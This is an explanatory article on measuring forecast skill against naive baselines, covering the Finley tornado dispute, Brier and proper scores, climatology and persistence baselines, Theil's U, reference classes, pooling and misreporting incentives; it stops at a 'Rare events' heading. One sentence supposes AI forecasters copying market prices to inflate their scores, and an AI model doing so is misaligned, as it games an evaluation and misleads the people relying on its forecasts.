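# Forecast skill against naive baselines in weather, economics, geopolitics and AI

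## What does it mean for a forecast to have skill?

Forecast skill is the accuracy of a set of forecasts compared with the accuracy of a simple rule on the same questions. This rule, called a naive baseline, might predict the average of past outcomes or no change since yesterday. A forecaster has skill only if they beat the baseline, however often their forecasts come true. Meteorologists developed most of the methods for measuring skill. Economists, conflict researchers and organisers of forecasting tournaments (competitions in which people put probabilities on future events) now make the same kind of comparison.

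The methods go back to a dispute over tornadoes. In the spring of 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the national weather service, began to predict whether conditions favoured tornadoes. He did so for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, puts the results for March to May into one table:

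| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley judged himself by the share of his forecasts that came true, which over the three months was 2,708 out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a person who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

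Finley made 95 errors (72 false alarms and 23 misses), while always forecasting "no tornado" would have led to 51. A skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's errors to the baseline's, so Finley's is 1 − 95/51, or about −0.86. A perfect forecaster would score 1, one who tied with the baseline would score 0, and one who did worse would score below 0.

Finley correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a hit rate of 0.549, and raised a false alarm on only 72 of the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, a false-alarm rate of 0.026. In November 1884 the logician and philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives Finley a score of about 0.52. Anyone who always forecasts the same thing scores 0, and anyone who guesses at random scores 0 on average.

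Both calculations are correct. They disagree because a false alarm counts as much as a miss in one and almost nothing in the other. When every error counts the same, tornado forecasts improve the score only if they come true more than half the time. Finley's came true 28 times in 100. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have made 51 errors, and his hundred warnings removed 28 of those but added 72 new ones. In Peirce's measure, a hit adds 1/51 and a false alarm subtracts only 1/2,752, so one hit offsets about 54 false alarms. Tornado forecasts then improve the score if they come true more often than the 1.8% of occasions on which tornadoes occurred. Finley's came true about 15 times as often as that.

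Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, criticizes both measures. If Finley had tossed a coin after each tornado forecast and withdrawn the forecast on tails, his share of correct forecasts would have risen to 97.4%, even though he was discarding useful forecasts at random. Peirce's measure would have dropped to 0.26. But Peirce's measure depends almost entirely on the 28 hits and 23 misses, and Finley could have doubled his false alarms and lost less than 0.03. One miss lowers the score 54 times as much as one false alarm. A missed tornado generally does more damage than a false alarm, so this weighting is probably closer to what the public cared about, but the ratio comes from the rarity of tornadoes, not from a judgement of how much harm a miss does.

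Luck does not explain the score of 0.52. Stephenson puts its standard error at about 0.07, which is too small because tornadoes in neighbouring districts on the same afternoon are hardly independent. But the score would be distinguishable from zero even with a much larger standard error.

### Accuracy, skill and naive baselines

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happened. Skill is accuracy relative to a naive baseline on the same questions. Gilbert may have been the first to use the word in this sense, writing of "skill in inference" to mean the correct forecasts beyond those a random guesser would get.

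Accuracy and skill differ because some things are easier to forecast than others. Suppose a forecaster predicts whether each coming season will be cold, normal or warm, where each has been equally common in the past, and gets 40% right. Guessing would get about 33% right, so this forecaster has some skill (1 − 60/66.7, or 0.10). Finley got 96.6% right, but his skill is negative by the same formula. Because difficulty varies, two forecasters' raw scores are comparable only if both answered the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that a worse score in one place or season may only mean that the weather was harder to predict.

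Three baselines do most of the work:

- Climatology is a forecast of the historical average or the historical distribution; economists call it the unconditional mean, and for yes-or-no questions it is the base rate, that is, how often an event of the kind has happened.
- The no-change forecast repeats the latest value; meteorologists call it persistence and economists call it a random walk.
- Trend extrapolation continues the past rate of change.

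Which of them makes the fair test depends on the question, and a forecaster can easily beat one and lose to another.

### The scores

For a forecast of a single number x, when the outcome is y, the usual penalty is the squared error:

squared error = (x − y)²

JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, the online guide of a World Meteorological Organization working group, gives temperature forecasts for a run of ten days. On one day the forecast was 5 °C and the temperature was −1 °C, so the squared error was 36. The average squared error over the ten days was 10.

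The general skill score sets any such average against the baseline's:

skill score = (forecast's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

When a perfect score is 0, as it is for errors, the formula simplifies to 1 − (forecast's score / baseline's score). Over the last nine of the ten days, the forecast's squared errors total 64. A no-change forecast's would have totaled 249, so the skill score against it is 1 − 64/249, or 0.74. Against a climatological average of 14 °C, the value the guide assumes, the skill score is 1 − 64/283, or 0.77.

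Probabilities for yes-or-no events need a different penalty. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the standard one in 1950. With p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if not,

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Under the Brier score, a 70% forecast of rain gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always forecasting 50% gets 0.25.

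Some tournaments use a version that runs from 0 to 2, which is closer to Brier's own. It adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, "no" as well as "yes". In Mr Honner's *The Brier Score* (2023), the same 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 for "rain" and another 0.09 for "no rain", or 0.18 in total. Dividing by two converts this to the 0-to-1 version. The skill score is the same on both scales because the factor of two cancels.

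With more than two outcomes, the full sum also reflects how a forecaster spread probability across the outcomes that didn't happen. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a football example in which two forecasters each give Brazil a 50% chance of winning, and Brazil wins. After halving the sum, the forecaster who put the remaining 50% on a draw scores 0.25, while the one who put 30% on a draw and 20% on a defeat gets a better score of 0.19.

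*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) recounts that Brier wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Such a score is now called a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is best when forecasters report what they believe, and it is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% and reports p. The expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which equals 0.21 + (p − 0.7)². Lower scores are better, and the forecaster can get the minimum of 0.21 only by reporting p = 0.7.

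Many natural-looking scores fail this test. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus gives the example of a score equal to the probability that the forecaster put on the correct outcome. Our forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect 0.58 by being honest and 0.70 by claiming to be certain. Finley's share of correct forecasts has a similar flaw, since someone who thinks a tornado has a 28% chance does best by forecasting none. Even a proper score can stop favoring honest forecasts when it is divided by a baseline's score, though for the Brier score the gain from dishonest forecasts shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

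Metaculus uses a different proper score from Brier's, the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who called the event impossible gets an infinitely bad score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is.

For a quantity such as temperature or inflation a forecaster can give a whole probability distribution, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to that case. F(x) is the stated probability that the value comes out at or below x. The indicator 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if it did and 0 if it did not:

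CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the Brier score to the forecast probability of "at or below x" for every threshold x, then adds up the results over all thresholds. Suppose a forecast gives even chances to 18 °C and 22 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 20 °C. At every threshold between 18 °C and 22 °C, the forecast probability differs from the outcome (0 or 1) by 0.5, so the CRPS is 0.5² × 4 °C, or 1 °C. A single-number forecast of 18 °C would have scored 2 °C, its absolute error. Forecasters can therefore compare single-number forecasts and full distributions on one scale.

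Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* evaluates an American system's forecasts of Europe's average summer temperature from 1983 to 2009, started in April and early May of each year. The system's CRPS was 0.138 °C, compared with 0.215 °C for climatology and 0.179 °C for a rule that moves the previous summer's temperature part of the way towards the average. Its skill score was therefore 0.36 against climatology but only 0.23 against the other rule, which beat climatology because summers were getting warmer. The exact figures deserve little weight, because Siegert meant the case as an illustration and fitted the baselines, and a correction for the system's warm bias, to the same 27 summers used to score the forecasts.

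### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

A single Brier score does not reveal why a forecaster did well or badly. In 1973 Allan Murphy, the same Murphy who later wrote up the Finley affair, showed how to split it into parts. Sort the forecasts into groups by the probability stated, and find how often the event happened in each group. Then compute three quantities:

- Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group. It is 0 if events given 30% happen 30% of the time. Meteorologists call good calibration "reliability".
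- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall base rate. It is large if the forecaster manages to sort occasions into likely and unlikely ones.
- Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. No forecaster can influence it.

The result is

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Siegert shows why by comparing the forecasts with a corrected copy, in which each stated probability is replaced by the frequency with which the event happened when that probability was given. Miscalibration is the improvement in the Brier score from the original to the corrected copy. Resolution is the corrected copy's improvement over a constant forecast of the base rate, and uncertainty is the Brier score of that constant forecast. Miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty equals the original score, because the other terms cancel.

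The skill score against the base rate follows directly, since the baseline's Brier score is the uncertainty:

skill = 1 − (miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty) / uncertainty = (resolution − miscalibration) / uncertainty

So a forecaster has skill against the base rate only if resolution exceeds miscalibration. Perfect calibration alone is not skill, because someone who always forecasts the base rate is also perfectly calibrated.

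The same formula applies to Finley's tornado forecasts if we read them as probabilities of 100% and 0%. Multiplied by 2,803, the number of forecasts, the terms are 52.0 for miscalibration, 7.1 for resolution and 50.1 for uncertainty. They combine as 52.0 − 7.1 + 50.1 = 95, the number of errors he made. His skill score is (7.1 − 52.0)/50.1, or −0.90. (It was −0.86 earlier because always forecasting no tornado is a slightly worse baseline than always forecasting 1.8%.) The whole deficit comes from miscalibration, because if he had forecast 28% instead of 100% and 0.9% instead of 0%, miscalibration would have been zero and his skill score would have been 7.1/50.1, or +0.14.

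I think the best answer to whether Finley had skill is that his maps did separate dangerous days from safe ones, but a yes-or-no forecast was a bad way to convey that. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle reached the same figure, 0.142, by a different method within months of Finley's paper.

The +0.14 relies on hindsight, since Finley could not have known in March that 28% was the right number. The baseline does too, because the 1.8% comes from the same three months. H. H. Clayton objected in 1889 to calculating baselines from the forecast period and wanted to use the frequencies of earlier years instead. Murphy agrees that the practice understates skill, since a forecaster gets no credit for foreseeing an unusual season.

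Rare events also make it easy to get a good raw Brier score without skill. The constant 1.8% forecast has no skill, yet it scores 0.018 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1.

Resolution usually declines as forecasts reach further ahead. The climatologist Wladimir Köppen gave an early example from Hamburg in the summer of 1883. After daily forecasts of "warm", the weather was warm 77% of the time and cold 8%; after daily forecasts of "cold", it was never warm and was cold 95% of the time. But cold weather followed 50% of the "warm" forecasts made a month ahead and 54% of the "cold" ones, so those forecasts had almost no resolution. The predictability horizon is the lead time beyond which forecasts no longer beat the naive baseline. For Hamburg's temperatures in 1883, it lay somewhere between a day and a month.

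## Which simple forecast should serve as the baseline?

A skill score depends on the baseline as much as on the forecast, so forecasters can look better by choosing a weak baseline. For a quantity that fluctuates around a steady average, simple algebra shows which baseline is weak and when. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, compared the errors of climatology, no-change and the best mix of the two. Meteorologists had known the main results for more than 30 years by then, and Murphy was surprised at how little they had changed the way people measured skill.

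### Climatology, no-change and the best mix

Suppose a quantity has a constant average m and a constant variance s², which is its average squared distance from m. Let x be today's value, y the value on the target date, and r the correlation between them. If r is 1, y equals x, and if r is 0, x doesn't help predict y.

Climatology always forecasts m, so its average squared error is the variance:

climatology's error = s²

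No-change forecasts x. Its error, y − x, equals (y − m) − (x − m). Squaring this and averaging gives s² for each bracket, minus twice their covariance, which is rs²:

no-change's error = s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

No-change therefore beats climatology only if 2(1 − r) is less than 1, which means the correlation r must exceed 0.5. Below that, most of today's departure from the average will have faded by the target date, so carrying all of it forward gives a worse forecast than ignoring it.

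A mix of the two carries forward a fraction w of today's departure and forecasts m + w(x − m). Its average squared error is s²(1 − 2wr + w²), which is smallest when w equals r:

best mix's error = s²(1 − r²)

Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022) derive the same rule for solar radiation in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*. When the correlation between the current value and the one being forecast is 0.7, the forecast is 70% of the current value plus 30% of the average, and its mean squared error is about half the variance. They warn that real errors are somewhat larger because instruments are imperfect and the weather does not follow the assumed process exactly.

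With s² set to 1, the errors are:

| Correlation r | Climatology | No-change | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

If r is 0.8 and a forecaster's average squared error is 0.30, the same forecasts have a skill score of 0.70 against climatology, 0.25 against no-change and 0.17 against the mix.

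When r is 0.3, no-change is the easiest baseline to beat. A forecaster with an error of 0.95 has a skill score of 0.32 against no-change and 0.05 against climatology, but −0.04 against the mix. Quoting only the 0.32 would be a claim of skill for forecasts that are less accurate than a weighted average of no-change and climatology.

Correlation usually falls as the target date moves further away, so which of the two simple rules is more accurate depends on the lead time. Fraedrich (2007), in *Forecasting*, gives the example of an artificial atmosphere where the correlation shrinks by a constant factor at each step. If the factor is 0.8, the squared error of no-change, as a multiple of climatology's, is 0.40 after one step, 0.72 after two and 0.98 after three, and no-change falls behind climatology after 3.1 steps. As the correlation approaches zero, the squared error of no-change approaches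 twice that of climatology, and its root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) approaches √2 times climatology's. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) notes this √2 ratio and counts a model's skill as "useful" only if the model beats both rules.

Using the weather from a randomly chosen past day as the forecast also gives an error of 2s², so random guessing is rarely the right comparison for a quantity like temperature, as JWGFVR notes.

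Fraedrich nevertheless gives no-change a special status, arguing that the point of forecasting is to predict change and that only forecasts that beat no-change have skill at that. This seems too lenient a test when the correlation is low. Someone who knows only that unusually hot days tend to be followed by milder ones will beat no-change, and climatology and the mix already account for that tendency.

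### Seasons and trends

The formulas assume a steady average, but most series have seasons or trends. For temperature, the overall average is a poor forecast in January and in July. *WeatherBench* (2020), a dataset for comparing machine-learning weather forecasts, includes the errors of several simple rules for temperature about 1.5 km above the ground. Five days ahead, the root-mean-square error was 5.51 °C for the overall average, 4.56 °C for a no-change forecast and 3.50 °C for the average of that week of the year. A linear regression, one of the simplest statistical models, had an error of 3.44 °C. Based on squared errors, the regression's skill score is 0.61 against the overall average, 0.43 against no-change and only 0.03 against the weekly average.

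Solar forecasters can't simply assume "no change" within a day, since that would mean forecasting noon's sunshine for midnight. Voyant and colleagues instead divide the measured sunshine by what a cloudless sky would give at that hour, and hold the ratio constant. If the sun delivers 300 watts per square metre at 9 a.m., when a clear sky would give 500, the forecast for noon is 60% of noon's clear-sky value.

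For seasonal business and economic data, the usual baseline repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle. A shop's December sales are a bad guide to its January sales, and the previous January's are much better.

No-change is a nearly useless baseline for a series that grows steadily. Suppose a series stood at 50 last year and 100 this year, and reaches 210 next year. A forecaster who predicts 150 foresees less than half of the growth. No-change misses by 110 and the forecaster by 60, so the skill score is 1 − 60²/110², or 0.70. Any forecast between 100 and 320 beats no-change. Trend extrapolation, which assumes another doubling, predicts 200 and misses by 10. The same forecaster's skill score against that baseline is 1 − 60²/10², or −35.

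Trend extrapolation is a bad baseline for a series that has no trend, because it projects random changes forward as if they were trends. In Fraedrich's artificial atmosphere, where the correlation from one step to the next is 0.8, continuing the latest change gives a squared error of 0.88 one step ahead, compared with 0.40 for a no-change forecast. The errors of trend extrapolation also grow quickly with lead time. Fraedrich notes that seasonal forecasters have had some success continuing only half of the recent change.

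A baseline can also combine all three rules. Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, built one for El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. It weights the current state, the recent month-to-month trend and the long-run average by how well each worked in the past.

### Theil's U and scaled errors

Economists make the comparison with no-change so often that they have their own statistic for it, named after the Dutch economist Henri Theil:

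U = √(forecast's average squared error / no-change's average squared error)

A U of 0 means a perfect forecast, 1 means the forecast is as accurate as no-change, and anything above 1 means it is less accurate. The skill score against no-change is 1 − U², so a U of 0.9 gives a skill score of 0.19.

Estima, which publishes the econometrics program RATS, says in its manual that U for interest rates usually falls between 0.8 and 1.0. It warns that a much lower U may not be impressive, because almost any reasonable method gets a low U on a series with a strong trend. In the manual's example, a model forecasting US gross national product overestimated output on average at every horizon shown, and by more at longer horizons, yet U stayed around 0.6. The no-change forecast did worse because it assumes that the economy never grows.

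Two formulas carry Theil's name, so readers also have to check which U they are looking at. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* compares them on an invented series that alternates between −1 and 1. One forecaster predicts 0 in all but the last period and misses by about 1 each time. The other predicts 3 when the value is 1 and −3 when it is −1, always missing by 2. The formula above correctly ranks the first forecaster ahead, with a score of 0.50 against 1.00. The other formula, often labelled U1, gives 0.96 and 0.50, which puts the worse forecaster ahead. U1 divides the errors by the size of the forecasts and outcomes instead of by the errors of a no-change forecast, so large forecasts lower the score.

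The example also shows the limits of the good version. The second forecaster ties with no-change only because no-change works very badly on a series that reverses at every step. Always forecasting the average, 0, would halve the error.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed a different ratio, the mean absolute scaled error:

scaled error = forecast's average absolute error / average absolute change from one period to the next in the earlier data

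If monthly sales used to change by 20 units on average and the forecasts miss by 15, the scaled error is 0.75. Hyndman and Koehler wanted a measure that works across many different series, unlike percentage errors, which become infinite when the true value is zero. Zeros occur in ordinary data, including two of their three examples, the monthly stock returns of the Walt Disney Corporation and sales of a lubricant in large containers. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, adds that the scaled error fits the standard statistical tests of whether two forecasters are equally accurate, while various other measures do not.

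A forecast can have a scaled error above 1 and still beat no-change, because the denominator is the error of no-change one period ahead in the earlier data, whatever the forecast's lead time. If a series follows a random walk, the typical error of no-change grows with the square root of the lead time. Four periods ahead, no-change itself has a scaled error of about 2, so a forecast with a scaled error of 1.5 is more accurate.

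For seasonal data, the denominator can be the average change from the same point in the previous cycle. Yohou's *Forecast Accuracy*, a guide to a forecasting program, recommends a cycle of 7 days for daily data with a weekly pattern and 12 months for monthly data with a yearly pattern.

### Base rates and reference classes

For yes-or-no questions, whether a forecaster appears skilled can depend on the baseline. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove that no proper score in a large class that includes the Brier score can treat all unskilled forecasts as equally bad. If an event happens 10% of the time, always forecasting 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09, always forecasting 50% gets 0.25, and picking a probability at random between 0 and 1 gets 0.33 on average. A forecaster with a score of 0.15 beats the last two but loses to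 the first. Jolliffe and Stephenson think the most rational approach is to require a better score than any unskilled forecast could get, which under the Brier score means beating a constant forecast of the base rate.

The base rate for daily rain in one city is easy to find because there are thousands of similar days. For a one-off event, a forecaster has to decide which past cases count as similar. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

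The baseline for Donald Trump's chance of re-election in November 2020 depends on which past elections are counted. Since the Second World War, eleven sitting presidents had stood in a November election and eight had won, a base rate of 73%. But there was a recession in 2020, and only three of the eleven, Gerald Ford in 1976, Jimmy Carter in 1980 and George H. W. Bush in 1992, had faced one in the election year or the year before, and all three lost. Few people would forecast 0% from three cases, and a common correction adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, which makes the base rate 1 in 5, or 20%.

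Trump lost, so a forecaster who had given him a 40% chance would have a Brier score of 0.16. The forecaster's skill score would be 0.70 against the 73% baseline, which scores 0.53, and −3 against the 20% baseline, which scores 0.04. One question is far too few to measure skill, but a tournament's baseline score averages the results of many such choices.

Both base rates are defensible. The wider class has more cases, but some of the elections, such as Dwight Eisenhower's in 1956, took place in very different conditions. The narrower class is more like 2020 but has only three cases. The recession rule separates all the losers from all the winners, which is also suspicious, because with eleven elections and dozens of facts about each, anyone looking for a pattern would almost certainly find one.

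There is probably no general way to choose the right reference class. Organisers can at least apply one mechanical rule to every question, such as using the frequency of similar events in the same country over the previous ten years, and write it down before the questions are settled. If two classes are equally plausible, they can calculate skill against both and see whether the conclusion changes. For some questions, the sensible baseline is a form of no-change forecast, which predicts that the current situation will continue, for example that a ceasefire will hold or a minister will stay in office.

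### Market prices and crowd averages

Prediction markets are a much harder baseline to beat. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents means they put the chance at roughly 30%. The price can reflect polls, base rates, news from an hour ago and traders' private information.

The average of a crowd's forecasts is hard to beat for a different reason. A piece of algebra that Fraedrich uses for sets of weather forecasts applies to people too:

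squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their forecasts

Suppose one person gives an event a 50% chance, another gives it 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.13. The average of their forecasts is 70%, which scores 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts. A crowd's average forecast therefore always scores at least as well as its members do on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. The person who said 90% still beat the average forecast, but nobody knew beforehand who that would be.

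Market prices and crowd averages are not naive baselines, because they combine other people's insight. A forecaster can fail to beat them and still have a great deal of skill. If the base rate has a Brier score of 0.21 on a set of questions and the market has 0.12, a forecaster who also scores 0.12 has a skill score of 0.43 against the base rate and zero against the market. The right comparison depends on the purpose, since this forecaster would be useful to a ministry with no market to consult but not to a trader.

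If a market exists, a high score against the base rate may also mean that the forecaster copied the market price, which is a particular worry with AI systems. Comparing a forecast with the market price is fair only if the price comes from the moment the forecaster answered, because a later price reflects more news.

### Choosing the baseline beforehand

Murphy reports general agreement that the baseline should be the most accurate of the available naive methods. Voyant and colleagues adopt the same rule, and *Standard of reference in operational day-ahead deterministic solar forecasting* (2019) explains that it avoids exaggerating skill. Based on a year of hourly forecasts at 32 sites, the paper recommends the best mix of climatology and no-change forecasts as the baseline for day-ahead solar forecasting.

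The most accurate simple method can be identified only after the outcomes are known, and a baseline chosen at that point is not naive. Imagine 20 people who each answer 20 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. The best of them will usually get 14 or more right. If the organiser makes that person the baseline, a forecaster who got 13 right is judged to have no skill, even though they did better than most of the coin-tossers and the winner was only lucky.

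A milder form of hindsight is common in weather research. *Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* (2015), on solar radiation forecasts, builds its climatology from observations from the same period over which it scores the forecasts. Finley's 1.8% base rate had the same flaw.

Choosing the baseline in hindsight can help forecasters as well as hurt them, because someone who has seen the results can report skill against no-change or climatology, whichever looks better. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, lists two requirements that would prevent most of these problems, which are to test a method against reasonable alternatives and to fix the criteria in advance. In practice, a forecaster can try every simple rule on earlier data, pick the best one for each lead time, and keep it as new outcomes come in. If another rule does better on the new data,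 the skill score will be somewhat too high, but that is a smaller problem than comparing forecasts with a rule that nobody could have chosen in advance.

Choosing a base rate early also has a technical advantage. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that the Brier skill score remains fully proper if the base rate comes from data other than the outcomes being forecast.

Choosing the strongest naive rule as the baseline leaves open how complicated a naive rule may be. Voyant and colleagues propose one that uses two past values and has to be solved numerically. They admit that calling it naive may seem odd, but argue that somebody has to do the calculation only once. Knaff and Landsea offer a more useful criterion. They chose their predictors so that their scheme would not rely on an understanding of the physics of El Niño. By that test, a weighted average with carefully estimated weights is still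 naive, but a crude guess based on knowing what warms the Pacific is not.

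## When does a skill score mislead?

Even the right kind of baseline can give a misleading skill score if it is calculated over the wrong set of cases. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one town and 90% in another, and a forecaster knows only these two figures. Forecasting 10% every day for the dry town and 90% for the wet one gives a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, in each. Across both towns it rains half the time, so a baseline that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster's skill score is then 1 − 0.09/0.25, or 0.64, even though they can't tell which days will be wet in either town.

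### Pooling unlike cases

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, simulated unpredictable weather on two small islands. They drew each day's temperature at random around the island's own average, and drew the forecasts at random from the same distribution, so the forecasts should have shown no skill at predicting temperatures above zero. Yet over 40,000 simulated days per island, the Brier skill score and two other common measures were higher the further apart the islands' averages were.

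A forecaster who knows only which town is wet has zero skill when the baseline is each town's own rain frequency. That knowledge is real, but a naive baseline can get it from a table of local averages.

Pooling also makes real differences between forecasters look smaller. A forecaster who cuts the Brier score in both towns from 0.09 to 0.072 has a skill score of 0.20 against the local frequencies. Against the pooled 50%, that forecaster scores 0.71, while one who only forecasts the local frequencies scores 0.64.

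Hamill and Juras found a large effect in real forecasts too. They scored forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the contiguous United States, for January and February of 25 years. They used the equitable threat score, which is the share of hits among all occasions when heavy rain was forecast, observed or both, after adjusting for hits expected by chance. The score was 0.415 when they pooled every location, but about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often heavy rain falls there and averaged the groups' scores. The forecasts did have skill, but the rainy regions had both the best forecasts and most of the events, so they dominated the pooled score.

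The remedy is to calculate skill separately for each group of similar cases, against that group's own base rate, and then average the results. Dividing the total forecast error by the total baseline error is not enough, even if the baseline uses local base rates. If skill is 0 where it rains on 2% of days and 0.5 where it rains on 50%, the average is 0.25, but the ratio of the totals gives 0.46 because nearly all the baseline's errors come from the second place. Forecasters can also change the event to "wetter than usual for this place", which is equally common everywhere. Hamill and Juras also suggest checking that the climatological forecast itself scores zero.

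Forecasting tournaments often mix questions with very different base rates. Suppose half the questions ask whether a particular leader will lose office within a month, which happens 2% of the time, and half ask whether a share index will end the month higher, which happens about 50% of the time. A contestant who always answers 2% to the first type and 50% to the second gets a Brier score of 0.135. Always forecasting 26%, the overall frequency of "yes", scores 0.192, so the contestant appears to have a skill score of 0.30. Against a constant 50%, another common baseline, it would be 0.46. The skill score is zero against a baseline that uses each question type's own base rate.

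### How a forecaster can gain by misreporting

Dividing a forecaster's Brier score by the baseline's can reward misreporting. Suppose the baseline forecast is always 10%, and the forecaster believes the event has a 30% chance. If the event happens, the baseline's Brier score is 0.81, so the division multiplies the forecaster's score by about 1.2. If it doesn't happen, the baseline's score is 0.01, and the multiplier is 100. Errors are therefore penalised far more heavily when the event doesn't happen, so the forecaster can expect a better score by reporting a probability well below 30%.

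If there is only one question, an honest 30% has an expected skill score of

1 − (0.3 × 0.49/0.81 + 0.7 × 0.09/0.01) = −5.5

while a false report of 0.5% has an expected skill score of +0.63. Averaging the skill scores of many single questions has the same flaw, however many there are. Dividing the total over all questions by the baseline's total is much safer. If the forecaster believes 30% on each of ten independent questions, the best report is about 15%. With a hundred questions it is about 29%. Gneiting and Raftery credit Murphy with showing in 1973 that the gain from misreporting fades in this way.

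The problem remains when the base rate is fixed in advance, as the 10% was in this example, unless the divisor is fixed too. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that the score stays proper if the divisor is the baseline's long-run score, here 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, because that number doesn't depend on the outcomes. A tournament can avoid the issue by ranking people on raw Brier scores and calculating skill only afterwards.

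### Small samples and unattainable scores

A baseline estimated from only a few cases can make a skill score much too high or too low. Suppose an event's true rate is 50% and a forecaster with no skill always says 50%. A baseline that averages ten earlier outcomes will usually miss the true rate slightly, so its expected Brier score is 0.275 instead of 0.25, and the forecaster appears to have a skill score of about 0.09. A baseline that averages the same ten outcomes the forecaster is scored on will fit their random variation, so its expected score is 0.225 and the forecaster's apparent skill is about −0.11. With 100 outcomes, both errors shrink to about 0.01.

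Hamill and Juras recommend calculating the base rate from a long record of other cases. If there isn't one, the base rate for each case can be calculated from the remaining cases, a method called cross-validation.

Seasonal forecasters rarely have more than a few decades of cases, and Mason, in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, worries that they will discard useful forecasts because of a negative skill score. He gives an example of ten forecasts of above-median rainfall, five at 80% and five at 20%. Rainfall was above the median in three of the years forecast at 80% and two of those forecast at 20%. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.28, while always forecasting the 50% base rate would score 0.25, so the skill score is −0.12. Forecasts of 60% and 40% would have had a skill score of +0.04. Mason prefers to measure how often forecasts rank a wetter year above a drier one. These forecasts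 do so 60% of the time if ties count as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

He is right that such forecasts can contain information. But a farmer who took the 80% at face value would have been further from the truth than one who assumed 50%, so the negative score is a fair assessment of the forecasts as issued. A ranking measure can help decide whether the forecasts are worth recalibrating. Ten cases are also far too few to show a real difference between three out of five and two out of five.

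The argument goes back to a 2004 paper in which Mason also claimed that the Brier skill score is proper. Gneiting and Raftery reject that claim, as do Jolliffe and Stephenson.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues against using skill scores for probability forecasts. One of his three criticisms is that a perfect score is usually unattainable. Measurements of the atmosphere are never exact, so even a flawless model can only give probabilities. Suppose the real chance of rain is 30% on half of all days and 70% on the other half, and a forecaster always knows which. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. That gives a skill score of 0.16, and nobody could do better. A reader who sees 0.16 may think the forecasts could be much better. Comparing the forecaster with the best score possible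 from the available observations would be more informative, but nobody knows that score outside a simulation.

Another criticism is that skill scores are biased in small samples. Wheatcroft considers two forecasters whose random errors are equally large on average. If one is scored against the other using squared errors over N forecasts, the expected skill score is −2/(N − 2) instead of zero. That is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.02 for a hundred. The result is the same whichever forecaster is the baseline, so on average each looks worse than the other. The bias arises because the score divides by the baseline's error. An unusually small baseline error can push the score far below zero, but the score can never exceed 1.

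He also argues that dividing by the baseline's score destroys useful meaning. With the base-2 logarithmic score, a one-bit advantage means that a forecaster typically put twice as much probability on what happened. The skill score does not preserve this, because a half-bit advantage becomes 0.5 if the baseline's score is one bit and 0.1 if it is five.

Wheatcroft recommends reporting the plain difference between the forecast's score and the baseline's, which is unbiased. But the difference is hard to interpret without the baseline's score, because an improvement of 0.02 is large if the baseline scores 0.03 and modest if it scores 0.25. Forecasters who publish both raw scores and the number of forecasts let readers calculate either the difference or the skill score.

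### Rare events

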